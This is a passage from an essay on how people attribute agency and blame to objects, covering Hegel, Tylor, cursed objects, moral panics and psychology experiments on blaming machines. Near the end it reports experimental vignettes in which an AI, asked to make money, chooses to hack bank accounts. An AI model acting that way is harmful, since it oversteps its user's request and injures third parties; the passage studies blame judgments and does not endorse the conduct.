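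Hegel called slavery unjust in itself, but said that people had to be mature enough for freedom and that slavery within a state was "a phase of education". He concluded that gradual abolition was wiser than sudden abolition, a question British politicians were debating at the time. Pietz thinks Hegel's view of Africans obviously served to justify the slave trade, and *Race and Colonialism in Hegel's Philosophy of Religion* likewise attributes to Hegel the view that even chattel slavery could civilise people.

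This is good evidence that a leading philosopher used the ranking to argue for delay, but not that the ranking caused the slave trade, which was centuries old by then. Bosman bought people at Ouidah and described how the Dutch branded them on the breast. He admitted that the trade would seem barbarous to his reader, but defended it as necessary without mentioning fetishes.

Hegel's exact words are uncertain because his editors assembled the book from several sets of lecture notes. Bernasconi (2024), in *Hegel and Egypt's African Element*, compares their versions with a new edition of the surviving notes. He thinks Hegel probably never said the famous line about leaving Africa "not to mention it again", partly because Hegel discussed Africa again at length when he came to Egypt. But the notes do confirm Hegel's contempt for Africans. Bernasconi argues that Hegel made them look even worse than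 his biased sources did because, in his theory of history, Egypt had to combine African savagery with a striving for freedom.

### Tylor on dreams and death

In *Primitive Culture* (1871), the English anthropologist Edward Burnett Tylor replaced fetishism with a broader theory. He defined religion at its minimum as belief in spiritual beings, and called that belief animism. He doubted travellers who said they had found tribes without any religion, and compared their reports with stories of tribes that had no language or fire.

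Tylor thought animism began as a reasonable answer to two questions: what does a living body have that a corpse lacks, and who are the figures that appear in dreams? Early people concluded that each person has a life, which leaves at death, and a phantom, which can appear to others far away. They combined the two into a soul, a thin, shadowy image of the person that gives the body life and can travel without it. Animals also live, die and appear in dreams, so people gave them souls too. Even weapons and clothes appear in dreams, which Tylor thought helped to explain why mourners buried such things with the dead. From souls people came to imagine independent spirits, then the great gods of polytheism, and finally a single supreme god. For Tylor, a fetish was an object that a spirit lived in or worked through.

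Tylor had no direct evidence for this sequence. He reconstructed it by ranking living peoples and treating those he placed lower as evidence of everyone's past. He thought few people would dispute a ranking that ran from Australian to Tahitian, Aztec, Chinese and Italian. He did not attribute the differences to inherited race, and he insisted that human minds worked much the same way everywhere. He also found many "survivals" of savage thought in Europe, including the séances then fashionable in London, and wanted anthropologists to help get rid of harmful ones. His ranking was less insulting than Hegel's, but it still gave colonial officials a guide to which peoples were supposedly mature.

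### What officials did with the ranking

Officials sometimes cited such beliefs as a reason for using force. In 1901 the British sent troops against the Aro, a trading people in what is now south-eastern Nigeria, who ran an oracle that the British called the Long Juju. Ralph Moor, the high commissioner, wanted to stop slave raiding, open the country to trade, and break the power of the oracle's priests, whom he accused of using superstition to cheat people. The troops destroyed the shrine. Moor's complaint about the priests had some basis, since people the oracle condemned could end up as slaves, but he also wanted control of the region's commerce.

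Judges also ranked peoples when deciding disputes about land. In 1918 the Privy Council, the highest court for Britain's colonies, decided who owned the unallotted land of Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. It said that some tribes were "so low in the scale of social organization" that civilised law could not accommodate their ideas of rights. It found that conquest had ended whatever rights the inhabitants had held, and awarded the land to the Crown. The court ranked peoples by their institutions and did not need to consider whether they believed in spirits.

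Europeans therefore seem to have used the ranking as a respectable reason for things they often wanted to do anyway, much as friars in Yucatán had used the charge of idolatry. This complicates the claim that treating things as agents feeds prejudice, because mocking other people for seeing minds in things also has a history of bigotry. The mockers rarely tried hard to find out what those people believed.

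### Marx turns the charge around

Karl Marx accused Europeans of fetishism. In an 1842 newspaper article, after reading de Brosses, he retold a story about people in Cuba who thought gold was the Spaniards' fetish. They held a feast for it, sang around it and threw it into the sea.

In *Capital* (1867), Marx called the commodity "a very queer thing". There is nothing mysterious about a carpenter making a table out of wood, but once the table is for sale, people treat its value as if it belonged to the table by nature, like its weight. Marx thought the value came from the way people organised their labour, and that a relation between people had come to look like a relation between things.

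This is close to the claim about escaping blame, because people who think prices come from the goods themselves will not ask who set up the system or who gains from it. The comparison with religion is weaker. Shoppers don't think a table wants anything, and they can believe that prices depend on scarcity and demand without attributing any power to tables. Marx also relied on his readers' low opinion of fetish worship to make the comparison sting.

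### Animism as a way of relating

In the late twentieth century some anthropologists began to argue that Tylor had misunderstood what animists were doing. Bird-David (1999), in *"Animism" Revisited*, drew on her fieldwork with the Nayaka, a hunter-gatherer people in southern India. One Nayaka woman showed Bird-David a stone that she said had "come towards" her while she was digging for roots. She had taken it home to live with her. The Nayaka treated this stone as a kind of person because of what had happened between it and the woman, and did not think that stones in general were alive. The anthropologist Irving Hallowell had heard something similar when he asked an Ojibwe man in Canada whether all the stones around them were alive. After thinking for a long time, the man answered, "No! But some are."

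Bird-David calls this a relational epistemology, meaning that the Nayaka learn about things by living with them and noticing how they respond. Harvey, a scholar of religion, similarly describes animists as people who treat the world as a community of persons, only some of whom are human. If Bird-David is right, animists often have no general theory about objects, whereas Tylor assumed they had a mistaken one.

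The obvious objection is that this makes animism impossible to refute. If talking to a stone is a way of relating to it, no discovery about stones could show that the speaker is mistaken. That may be acceptable for the Nayaka woman, who was not offering a hypothesis, but it is not acceptable for every belief that anthropologists call animist. People on the Guinea coast said that an oath-drink would kill a liar, which is either true or false. Bosman found that when a fetish failed to punish a thief, believers always had an explanation, as the European clergy did when cursed beetles stayed in the fields.

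Other critics think the newer anthropologists romanticise their subjects. Rane Willerslev, who lived with Yukaghir hunters in Siberia, wrote in 2013 that the hunters often laughed at the spirits they were supposed to revere. Respect for an animal can also involve lying to it. In *The Golden Bough*, James Frazer reports that Ostyak hunters in Siberia mourned a bear they had killed and told it that Russians had killed it with a Russian axe. They credited the bear with a mind and blamed outsiders for its death.

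Both objections are fair, but neither justifies Tylor's ranking of peoples. An anthropologist can think a belief is false without ranking a whole people by it. Bird-David's approach is most useful as a reminder to ask what people do with an object before deciding what they believe about it.

### Rivers as legal persons

In March 2017 New Zealand's Parliament passed an act making the Whanganui River a legal person. Māori tribes along the river had been seeking recognition of their authority over it since the 1870s, and in 1938 had begun a court case over the riverbed that lasted for decades. They have a saying, "I am the river, and the river is me." The act describes the river as a living whole from the mountains to the sea, including its "metaphysical elements", and gives it the rights, duties and liabilities of a person. Two people speak for it, one nominated by the tribes and one by the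 government. The settlement also included NZ$80 million for the tribes and a fund of NZ$30 million for the river's health.

The tribes clearly gained something when the law gave the river a standing that they already recognised. It is harder to say how much the river's personhood contributed, since the money and the tribes' formal role would have been valuable without it. The government also benefited, because it did not have to accept that Māori owned the river. The act left private property and existing water permits in place, so a hydroelectric scheme could keep diverting water from the headwaters.

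The act that made the river a person also named the people who must act for it, so someone was still responsible. Assigning responsibility proved harder in India, where, also in March 2017, a court in the state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons and appointed state officials as their guardians. The state appealed, asking among other things whether the families of people drowned in a flood could sue those officials for damages. That July the Supreme Court suspended the ruling.

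## Cursed objects and panics over harmful things, 1890 to 2025

Around the time British officials in Nigeria were condemning the Aro oracle as superstition, people in London were warning one another about a painted mummy case in the British Museum. Thomas Douglas Murray had bought it in Luxor in 1865 and soon afterwards shot off his arm while hunting quail. His fellow traveller Arthur Wheeler lost his fortune in a bank collapse. According to rumour, the case caused two decades of illness, accidents and early deaths in the Wheeler family, who gave it to the museum in 1889. The journalist W. T. Stead, who had warned that even talking about the curse was dangerous, told the story at dinner on the *Titanic* and died when the ship sank.

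### Tutankhamun and the occupation of Egypt

Luckhurst (2011), in *Exhumed tombs and legendary tales of doom*, argues that the ancient Egyptians had no real concept of a curse and that the British later imposed the idea on them. Curse stories multiplied after Britain occupied Egypt in 1882, and he reads them as a sign of British unease about the occupation. According to a London Review of Books review of his book on the subject, the surgeon Thomas Pettigrew unwrapped mummies as a public spectacle in the 1830s, decades before the occupation. He probably unwrapped more than forty, and once spent three hours hammering and chopping at one before he gave up. A newspaper called this nasty, but nobody suggested that he was cursed.

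The change in attitude is real, but the occupation can't fully explain it. The American novelist Louisa May Alcott published a story about a mummy's curse in 1869, thirteen years before British troops arrived. Luckhurst also says the Tutankhamun story broke exactly when Britain gave Egypt limited independence, but Britain had declared that independence more than a year earlier.

Newspapers had a simpler motive for writing about a curse, since their reporters could do it without getting into the tomb. Lord Carnarvon, who paid for Howard Carter's excavation, had sold exclusive coverage to *The Times*, which left rival papers' reporters in Luxor with little to print. He died from an infected mosquito bite on 5 April 1923, seven weeks after Carter opened the burial chamber. Jackson recalls in *Revenge of the Pharaonic Cobra* that the novelist Marie Corelli suggested there were mysterious poisons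 in the tomb, and that Arthur Conan Doyle went much further. Reporters also wrote about Carnarvon's three-legged dog, which supposedly howled and died at the same moment as its master.

Nelson tested the claim in *The mummy's curse* (*British Medical Journal*, 2002), using the 44 Westerners whom Carter had recorded as being in Egypt at the time. He counted 25 of them as exposed because they had attended the breaking of the seals, the opening of the sarcophagus or coffins, or the examination of the mummy. On average, the exposed people lived another 20.8 years after the date of exposure and died at 70, while the others lived another 28.9 years and died at 75. Nelson found neither difference statistically significant, and HealthDay's *Curses! Mummy Tale Not True* quotes his explanation that the exposed people were older to begin with and more often men.

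He found dates of death for only 11 of the 19 unexposed people, so the comparison is based on 36 deaths. A simple test on his published averages suggests that chance would produce a gap of eight years or more about one time in eight. The study is too small to rule out a mild curse, although the newspapers had described a stronger one.

The curse cast the people who took things from tombs as the offenders, at a time when the museum's Keeper of Egyptian Antiquities could get eight hundred skulls past an export ban by labelling them "bone manure". The fiction of the period portrayed Egyptians less favourably. In Guy Boothby's novel *Pharos the Egyptian*, a menacing Arab lays a curse that kills almost everyone in London. Such books probably reinforced contempt for Egyptians, but most of them appeared after Britain had occupied Egypt.

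### A diamond and a wine cabinet

A curse can also help sell an object. Smithsonian Magazine attributes the legend of the Hope Diamond to the jeweller Pierre Cartier, who told the Washington socialite Evalyn Walsh McLean that the stone brought grief to anyone who handled it. According to The Washington Times (2006), her first thought was "Oh, goody." She and her husband paid $154,000 for the diamond in January 1911. She had a priest bless it, then let guests dive for it in her swimming pool and put it on her Great Danes.

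A merchant bought the Hope Diamond in India. Richard Kurin, who wrote a history of the diamond, found that Cartier's tale of its theft from the eye of an idol came from a Victorian detective story, as IDEX Online reports. Live Science's *Is the Hope Diamond Really Cursed?* says more cautiously that historians suspect Cartier of embellishing existing rumours. This seems right, since an American newspaper had published a list of the diamond's supposed victims in 1908.

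After Evalyn Walsh McLean bought the Hope Diamond, her son died in a car accident, her daughter died of a drug overdose, and her husband left her and died in a sanatorium. People took these misfortunes as proof that the diamond was cursed. When the Smithsonian accepted it in 1958, one member of the public wrote that "the whole country will suffer". The curse story used a stock image of vengeful Hindu gods, but it is hard to find anyone it harmed. Cartier sold the diamond, McLean enjoyed the notoriety, and the museum got its most popular gem.

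The "dybbuk box" was an ordinary wine cabinet from a yard sale. In June 2003 Kevin Mannis, who restored furniture in Oregon, listed it on eBay, claiming that a Holocaust survivor had trapped a dybbuk, a malicious spirit from Jewish folklore, inside it. Mannis wrote that his mother had a stroke after he opened the box. She did have a stroke, but the box didn't cause it. A student bought the box for $140 and sold it the next February for $280 to Jason Haxton, a museum director. When the Los Angeles Times published *A jinx in a box?* (2004) that July, the auction page had received more than 140,000 hits. The folklorist Elliott Oring asked why none of the owners had just thrown the box away.

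Mannis admitted in 2021 that he had made up the story of the Dybbuk Box. Boing Boing's *The full story of the Dybbuk Box hoax* (2021) reports that he said he was dealing with a run of bad luck and trouble with his girlfriend, and was not after money. The low price he got for the box makes this believable. Other people profited more from the story, through a Hollywood film, a display in a Las Vegas museum and a trade in imitation boxes. Chess's *A Demon in a Box?*, an essay about occult talk of AI, notes that past and current owners still insist the box is cursed, and some now think Mannis cursed it himself.

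Ball argues in *Dybbuk boxes aren't real* that the hoax was antisemitic. In Jewish tradition a dybbuk attaches itself to a living person or animal, never to a box, and Mannis's expanded story blamed the Korean War and other disasters on occult acts by Jewish survivors. This resembles the medieval stories in which Christians imagined a power in an object and then blamed Jews for it. The difference is that Ball does not describe anyone who turned on Jews after buying a box. Her evidence shows that the story was insulting, but not whether it made its audience more hostile.

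### The Crying Boy

On 2 September 1985 the Sheffield *Star* reported a chip-pan fire at the home of Ron and May Hall in Swallownest, a mining village near Rotherham. The fire badly damaged the downstairs rooms, but a cheap print of a weeping child survived. Ron's brother Peter, a firefighter, had already warned the couple that he kept seeing the same picture in burnt houses. When Clarke (2026), in *Tears for Fears*, asked the reporter, John Murphy, where the curse came from, he answered, "In effect I think I created the idea".

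*The Sun* took up the story two days later. It was selling about 4.1 million copies a day and competing with the *Daily Mirror* for readers, and its editor, Kelvin MacKenzie, told his sceptical staff that the story had "legs". Readers rang in to report fires of their own. When the folklorist Georgina Boyes declined to give a supernatural explanation, the journalist interviewing her dropped her comments and looked for a witch instead.

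The fire service had a good explanation for the fires in which "crying boy" prints were found. Alan Wilkinson, a Rotherham fire officer, had recorded fifty since 1973 and attributed most of them to carelessness. His superior, Mick Riley, pointed out that shops had sold many of the prints, and that the high-density hardboard they were printed on is difficult to ignite. The *Star* published this explanation, but *The Sun* ignored it and offered to destroy any print that readers sent in. It received about 2,500. Two fire brigades refused to help burn them, calling it a publicity stunt, so staff took two vanloads to a site near Reading. *The Sun* published photographs of the burning on Halloween, with a scantily clad model feeding the flames.

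The affair looks like a moral panic, for which Goode and Ben-Yehuda listed five features, including concern and hostility. Readers were concerned enough to post framed pictures to London. There was also hostility, nearly all of it towards the pictures. One newspaper speculated that the artist had mistreated the child who posed for him, but nobody went after the artist, the shops or the owners.

People disagreed about the story. The *Mirror* called it a silly, irrational rumour, and some owners loved their prints and refused to give them up. *The Sun* estimated that shops had sold 50,000 signed prints, and another tabloid estimate put all sales at 250,000. By these estimates, the 2,500 prints that readers sent in were between 1 and 5 per cent of those sold.

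It is unusually easy to show that the alarm was disproportionate, because fire investigators had found the causes of the fires independently of it. The scare was also volatile. Clarke searched eleven newspapers and found 38 stories between September 1985 and April 1986. Coverage peaked in the first two months and declined steadily from November.

The Crying Boy scare clearly meets three of the criteria, meets the hostility criterion only if a picture can be a folk devil, and fails the consensus criterion. It also had none of the moral soul-searching that Garland considers essential. A newspaper kept it going for about eight weeks, and it harmed no group. On a small scale, though, it let people avoid responsibility, because a family that blamed a cursed picture did not have to think about the "careless acts and omissions" that Riley wanted householders to consider.

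MacKenzie was not simply cynical about it. When a colleague hung one of the prints in the newsroom, MacKenzie went white and told him to take it down. Years later he told the BBC that some stories are "too good to check".

### Comics, role-playing games and a toy elf

The campaign against comic books had much larger effects. In *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954), the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham claimed that crime and horror comics taught American children to steal, hurt people and enjoy cruelty. He relied on children he had seen in clinics, many of whom were already in trouble. Nearly all children read comics, so the fact that delinquents read them too proved little. In 2012 the library scholar Carol Tilley compared the book with Wertham's case notes and found that he had altered and combined cases. For example, he blamed comics for one girl's truancy without mentioning that she belonged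 to a gang and had run away from home.

In the spring of 1954, a US Senate subcommittee held televised hearings on comic books and juvenile delinquency. It did not recommend federal censorship, but the frightened publishers adopted a code that October, which banned vampires and werewolves, as well as the word "horror" in titles. Many comics closed. The people who made them did not escape the consequences in this case, as writers and artists lost their work over a harm that nobody had shown they caused. In 1955 Britain made it a crime to sell horror comics that were likely to fall into children's hands.

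Some objections to comics also expressed existing prejudices. Wertham described Batman and Robin as a homosexual "wish dream", and the publishers' code forbade any hint of "sex perversion", a rule that kept gay characters out of mainstream American comics for decades. But Wertham also opposed racism. He ran a low-cost clinic in Harlem and attacked comics for their racial stereotypes. The code's administrator, however, objected to a story in 1955 because its hero, an astronaut, was Black, according to the publisher William Gaines.

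In the 1980s American campaigners claimed that Dungeons & Dragons, a game in which players act out the adventures of imaginary characters, led teenagers into devil worship, suicide and murder. The best known campaigner was Patricia Pulling, whose son killed himself in 1982. She believed his school principal had put a curse on him during a game, and sued the principal and later the publisher. Courts dismissed her claims, and she founded a group called Bothered About Dungeons & Dragons.

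Pulling's evidence was a list of players who had died or killed. Such a list can't show that the game was to blame without a comparison to the death and killing rates among young people generally. About 12 in every 100,000 Americans aged 15 to 24 killed themselves each year in the mid-1980s, so we would expect about 120 suicides a year among a million players of that age even if the game had no effect. The game had millions of players, and Pulling's group collected only a few dozen cases over several years.

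No general ban followed, and the publicity helped sales. Some schools closed their clubs, and the publisher took the words "demon" and "devil" out of its 1989 edition. A Wisconsin prison stopped inmates from playing because it feared the game would encourage gangs. A federal appeals court upheld that ban in 2010, although the prison had no example of this happening.

The wider fear of Satanism seriously harmed some people. In 1994 Arkansas prosecutors used Damien Echols's black clothes and occult reading to support their theory that he and two other teenagers had murdered three boys in a ritual. His belongings served as evidence against him, much as a toad or a cat had served against people in Essex. A jury sentenced him to death. He and the other two left prison in 2011 under a deal that let them maintain their innocence.

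Some people claimed that Labubu dolls carried a demon. Labubu is a furry elf with sharp teeth that the artist Kasing Lung invented for a series of picture books based on Nordic and other European folklore. NDTV's *Here's Why Labubu Dolls Are Being Linked To Mesopotamian Demon 'Pazuzu'* traces the rumour to a since-deleted video that showed the doll beside an AI-generated image of Pazuzu. Utah State University's *From Toy to Global Sensation* reports that in 2025 influencers and exorcists urged parents to burn the dolls, and some families filmed themselves doing so. Other young people made fun of them. IntelliNews quoted consultants in Iraq who said that the doll contained a demonic spell and caused skin diseases.

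The city of Erbil, in Iraqi Kurdistan, banned Labubu dolls in July 2025. The official in charge, Hogir Ali, gave Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, two reasons other than the rumoured demon. Shops were selling the dolls in sealed "blind boxes", so families had to keep buying to get the one they wanted, and the doll's looks were "far from our customs and traditions". 964media's *Erbil bans Labubu dolls, citing impact to children and 'blind box' model* reports him saying that his staff had seized more than 4,000 dolls and would destroy them. The rumour may have made the ban more popular, but the complaint about blind boxes concerns what sellers do and would be just as reasonable whatever the doll looked like. Shopkeepers lost their stock, and no group of people was blamed.

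### Pit bulls and their owners

Dogs are a more difficult case because a dog really can attack someone, and a ban on a type of dog affects its owners. Britain passed the Dangerous Dogs Act in 1991 after several bad attacks, including one on a six-year-old girl in Bradford. The act made it a crime to own a pit bull terrier or any of three other types without a certificate of exemption. *The Use of Structured Professional Judgement* recounts that the government added the American Bully XL in February 2024, after a sharp rise in deaths the year before. In the United States, more than a thousand communities have adopted breed laws since the village of Tijeras, New Mexico, banned pit bulls in 1984.

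A breed ban, like the deodand, can take an animal from an owner who has done nothing wrong, although a deodand had to have killed someone. Negligent owners can still be prosecuted, because a separate section of the British act makes it an offence to be in charge of a dangerously out-of-control dog of any breed.

The evidence that these laws reduce bites is weak. The continued rise in hospital figures for dog bites in Britain doesn't by itself show that the act failed, because the banned types were always a small share of dogs and nobody knows what would have happened without the act. Nilson, Damsager and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of breed-specific dog legislation on hospital treated dog bites*, used a better method, following emergency visits for bites at Odense University Hospital in Denmark over time. They concluded that the Danish ban had a "highly limited" effect. But Malathi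 Raghavan and colleagues reported in 2013 that annual hospital admissions for dog bites in Manitoba, Canada, fell from 3.5 to 2.8 per 100,000 people after local pit bull bans.

These results may be compatible, because most bites are minor and come from ordinary dogs. A ban could leave the total number of bites almost unchanged and still prevent some of the worst injuries. This is the best argument for breed laws, and some evidence supports it. In 2011, surgeons at a hospital in San Antonio, Texas, reported on 82 dog-attack patients for whom they knew the breed. Three of the 29 patients attacked by pit bulls died, and none of the other 53 did. The pit bull victims also had more severe injuries.

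But the surgeons had no record of the breed for another 146 patients, and people are bad at recognising pit bulls. Linder (2018), in *The Black Man's Dog*, cites a Florida study in which DNA tests confirmed fewer than half of the dogs that shelter staff had called pit bulls. She also shows that counts of deaths differ widely. DogsBite.org, a group that supports bans, blames pit bulls for 65.6 per cent of fatal attacks, relying mostly on news reports. Veterinary researchers who studied 256 deaths thought they could establish the breed in only 17.6 per cent of them. A large, muscular dog may still plausibly do more damage when it bites, and a legislator could reasonably act on that without prejudice against its owners.

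Linder thinks many legislators had other reasons for banning pit bulls. Americans used to see the dogs as family pets and put them on recruiting posters in the First World War. In the 1980s the press began to link them with drug dealers and gangs, and later with hip-hop. Her research found that people think pit bull owners are most likely to be people of colour. She quotes a council member who said of a ban, "We don't want those people here", and argues that such laws can keep Black and Latino families out of white neighbourhoods.

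Tesler and McThomas (2024), in *The racialization of pit bulls*, tested the connection more directly. They found that most Americans associate the dogs with Black people, and that people with more hostile attitudes towards Black people think worse of pit bulls, even after allowing for other differences. When they subtly linked pit bulls with Black people in a national survey experiment, support for legalising the dogs fell. An earlier experiment with 525 students at two universities found no significant effect from a similar prompt, so the effect may be small or depend on how researchers produce it.

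In all this work, prejudice seems to pass from people to dogs. White Americans did not learn to fear Black men from pit bulls. The dogs' recent rise in popularity also suggests this. According to *How Changing Portraits and Opinions of "Pit Bulls" Undermined Breed-Specific Legislation*, it happened partly because they lost their association with Black owners. The portraits that improved their reputation mostly show them with white people.

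Blaming the owner puts responsibility back on a human being, but it can be just as prejudiced as blaming the dog. Linder describes a second popular view, that pit bulls are no worse than other dogs but their owners make them dangerous. Newspapers that took this view called the owners irresponsible and often criminal, and one analysis found that *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2000 consistently portrayed them as "the dregs of society".

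No one knows how much the bans have harmed Black and Latino families. Linder measured who people think owns pit bulls, and she acknowledges that there are no data on who actually does. A challenge under the Fair Housing Act, the US law against housing discrimination, would need evidence that the bans disproportionately exclude minority residents.

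## Experiments on why people blame things, 1944 to 2026

Court records show that people hanged pigs and priced carts that had killed someone, but rarely whether anyone thought the pig or the cart had meant to do it. Psychologists can get closer to an answer by changing one detail of a story and seeing whether people judge it differently. Their early experiments dealt with moving shapes and losing bets, and many of the recent ones deal with AI.

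### Triangles, broken computers and losing bets

In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, psychologists at Smith College, published an experiment with a short animated film. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a circle move around a rectangle with a flap that opens and closes like a door. Heider and Simmel asked 34 students to write down what happened. Only one described it in terms of geometry. The rest wrote about living beings, nearly always people, and many told a story in which the large triangle fought the small one and chased the circle. When they asked another 36 students what kind of person each shape was, nearly all described the large triangle as aggressive or something similar.

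The students presumably knew they were watching cut-out shapes. Heider and Simmel had also made the shapes move like people chasing and fighting, so a story about a bully was the easiest way to describe the film. The experiment shows that people readily describe moving things as having intentions, but not that they believe it. It gives some support to Holmes's guess that a moving object seems more alive than a still one, although a runaway cart, unlike the shapes, doesn't move as if it were chasing someone.

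In 2007 Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that three factors affect when people anthropomorphise. People know more about human beings than about anything else, so they draw on that knowledge to understand other things, especially things that look or move like people. They do this more when they badly need to explain or predict what something will do, and more when they are lonely. Waytz and other colleagues reported in 2010 that people whose computers broke down more often were more likely to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own. This fits the second factor, though people may simply talk that way when annoyed.

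The theory fits the Crying Boy scare quite well, since people whose houses had burnt wanted an explanation. But it doesn't predict when people will blame an object. For example, a lonely person who talks to a robot dog doesn't blame it for anything.

Bad outcomes also make people more likely to suspect that somebody caused them. In *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency* (2009), the psychologist Carey Morewedge had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. Participants guessed that their partner was a human, not a computer, more often after unusually mean offers than after unusually generous ones. They did so even when a human partner had no money at stake, so they were not just assuming that people are greedy. In two more experiments, participants placed bets they knew were equally likely to win or lose.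 They were more likely to think another person had influenced the result when they lost than when they won.

In Carnegie Mellon University's press release about the research, *When Bad Things Happen*, Morewedge says that this helps to explain why people blame ethnic, religious and political groups for their misfortunes. It may, but the experiments involved an unknown partner or participant, not a group that anyone already disliked, so they don't show that losing money makes people more prejudiced. The ultimatum game also fits poorly with the claim that machines draw blame away from people, because players who received a bad offer suspected a person when they could have blamed a computer.

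This tendency may start very early. Hamlin and Baron (2014), in *Agency Attribution in Infancy*, found that six-month-old babies treated a mechanical claw as an agent after it caused something bad, but not after it caused something good. Babies that young could not have learned this from stories about curses. Experiments on infants are difficult to repeat, though. When 37 laboratories tested Hamlin's better-known finding that babies prefer a helpful character to an unhelpful one, the babies showed no preference, so the claw result is also uncertain until someone repeats the experiment.

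### Sharks that deserve to die

It is hard to tell why people want to punish a human criminal, because one prison sentence can satisfy a desire for revenge, keep the criminal off the streets and deter others. Goodwin and Benforado (2015), in *Judging the Goring Ox*, avoided this problem by asking about animals. Killing one shark won't deter other sharks, and 204 participants rated their agreement that it would at an average of only 1.46 on a scale from 1 to 9. The likely remaining motives are to stop the shark from attacking again and to give it what it deserves.

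Goodwin and Benforado asked 253 Americans to read about attacks by a shark, a bull, a pit bull and a human bomber. Each attack either destroyed some property or killed a dog, a homeless man or a ten-year-old girl. The worse the loss seemed, the more people wanted the animal dead and thought it deserved to die, even after the researchers controlled for how dangerous people thought the animal was. A shark that kills a girl is, if anything, less dangerous than one that can kill a grown man, so concern for safety does not explain the pattern.

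Three further studies used only sharks:

| Participants | What they rated, from 1 to 9 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 153 students | How much a captured shark deserved death | 3.64 for the shark that had killed, 1.70 for a nearly identical one that had not |
| 407 adults | How painful its death should be | 2.75 for the shark that had killed, 1.74 for the other |
| 500 adults | How painful its death should be | 2.89 if it had killed a girl, 2.08 if it had killed a man who had secretly abused children |

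The last two results are the most convincing. The shark was certain to die in both stories, so making it suffer couldn't protect anybody.

Nearly all the ratings are well below the middle of the scale, and Goodwin and Benforado accept that the desire for revenge on animals may be weak in most people. They report that this desire, and not fear of the shark, accounted for the differences. That finding adds less than it seems to, because they measured the desire for revenge by asking how important it was to avenge the victim and how blameworthy the shark was, which is close to asking whether the shark deserved to suffer.

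Goodwin and Benforado suspect that people credited the shark with some low-level purpose, but they did not test this. People evidently can want to punish an animal they would not expect to know right from wrong. The experiments therefore make it easier to believe that the judges who hanged a figure of a horse, after its owner had already paid, were expressing blame. The Israelites who stoned the goring ox may have been blaming it too.

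*Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) describes how people rely on a wrongdoer's intentions and beliefs to different degrees when they judge wrongness, blame and punishment. The results of an experiment on one of these judgments may therefore not apply to the others.

### How much mind people see in a machine

The idea that blame follows from seeing a mind draws heavily on a survey that Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published in 2007. They asked more than 2,000 people to compare 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a robot and God. The answers fell along two dimensions. "Experience" is the capacity to feel things such as pain, pleasure and fear. "Agency" is the capacity to plan, remember and control oneself, which is much more than the capacity to act that people attribute to a falling beam. People gave the robot moderate agency but hardly any experience.

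They also thought that the characters with the most agency would most deserve punishment for causing a death. The correlation was 0.82, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This is unsurprising, because it compares average ratings of very different characters, and people would sooner punish a grown man than a frog. It also doesn't explain why one person blames a chatbot and another does not.

In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), Ladak, Wilks and colleagues updated the survey for newer machines. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. They had 975 Americans rate 14 AI systems and 12 other things, from a plate to an adult human, on scales from 0 to 100. Each person saw a picture and a short description of 13 of the 26.

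People saw little mind in any of the AI systems. Average ratings for agency ranged from 22 for Jennie, a robot puppy, to 39 for Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. Average ratings for experience ranged from 5 to 17, and people rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock.

Participants were more willing to hold the same systems responsible. Ladak and colleagues asked how wrong it would be for each one to harm a person, and how much moral responsibility it would deserve for a bad outcome. The average of the two answers was 23 for a Roomba vacuum cleaner and 55 for a Tesla with its Full Self-Driving software, about the same as for a chimpanzee. A human adult scored 94, and a corporation also scored far above every AI system, so participants still recognized that companies can do wrong.

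Cicero, a board-game program, had the highest rating for agency but one of the lowest for moral responsibility. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people were thinking about how much damage each system could do, since Cicero, unlike a car, can't kill anyone. If so, people assign responsibility based partly on potential harm and not only on the mind they attribute to the machine.

Mind did matter to some extent. Among the AI systems, a rating 10 points higher for agency went with a rating about 2.8 points higher for moral responsibility, and a rating 10 points higher for experience went with one 2.6 points higher. Together, agency and experience explained 11 per cent of the variation in moral responsibility ratings. People answered all the questions about a system on the same page, which may have encouraged matching answers. They were also judging a machine that had not hurt anyone, with nobody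 else in the story to blame.

In an earlier experiment that did describe a specific harm, Stuart and Kneer (2021, *Guilty Artificial Minds*) had 513 Americans read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot "who can take his own decisions". The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and whether many people fell ill. When nobody fell ill, it was because heavy rain had diluted the fertiliser.

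Blame depended far more on what Jarvis knew than on which type of agent he was. Knowledge accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, and the type of agent for about 4 per cent. People were about as willing to say that the robot knew what it was doing as to say that the employee or the company did. To check whether this was just a loose way of talking about a machine, Stuart and Kneer offered more cautious wordings, such as that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution, but people did not prefer them for the robot.

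Even so, when the pollution made people ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. They also seemed to blame the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, which is the opposite of how people usually judge humans. Stuart and Kneer think that once there are victims, people look for the human who is responsible. This is only a guess, because they didn't ask participants about any other human in the story. The difference between the two outcomes was also barely statistically significant. If the finding holds up, it counts against the fear that machines will take the blame in serious cases.

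### When the AI chooses the crime

By 2026 researchers were studying how people judge AI that acts on its own initiative. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with British and American participants, all about money stolen by hacking bank accounts. In the first, a user asks an AI to make money, and the AI decides to do it by hacking. The 50 participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45.

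The second and third experiments, with about 160 people each, varied who chose what. In the second, the AI always did the hacking. In the third, the human and the AI swapped roles.

| What happened | Blame for the AI | Blame for the human |
|---|---:|---:|
| The human tells the AI to hack banks, and it does | 47 | 87 |
| The human asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |
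| The AI tells the human to hack banks, and he does | 57 | 87 |
| The AI asks for money, and the human chooses to hack | 26 | 94 |

People blamed the human in the second row less than the one in the first, but this hardly shows him escaping blame. He asked for something innocent, so he deserves less blame than someone who orders a robbery, and people were responding to that difference.

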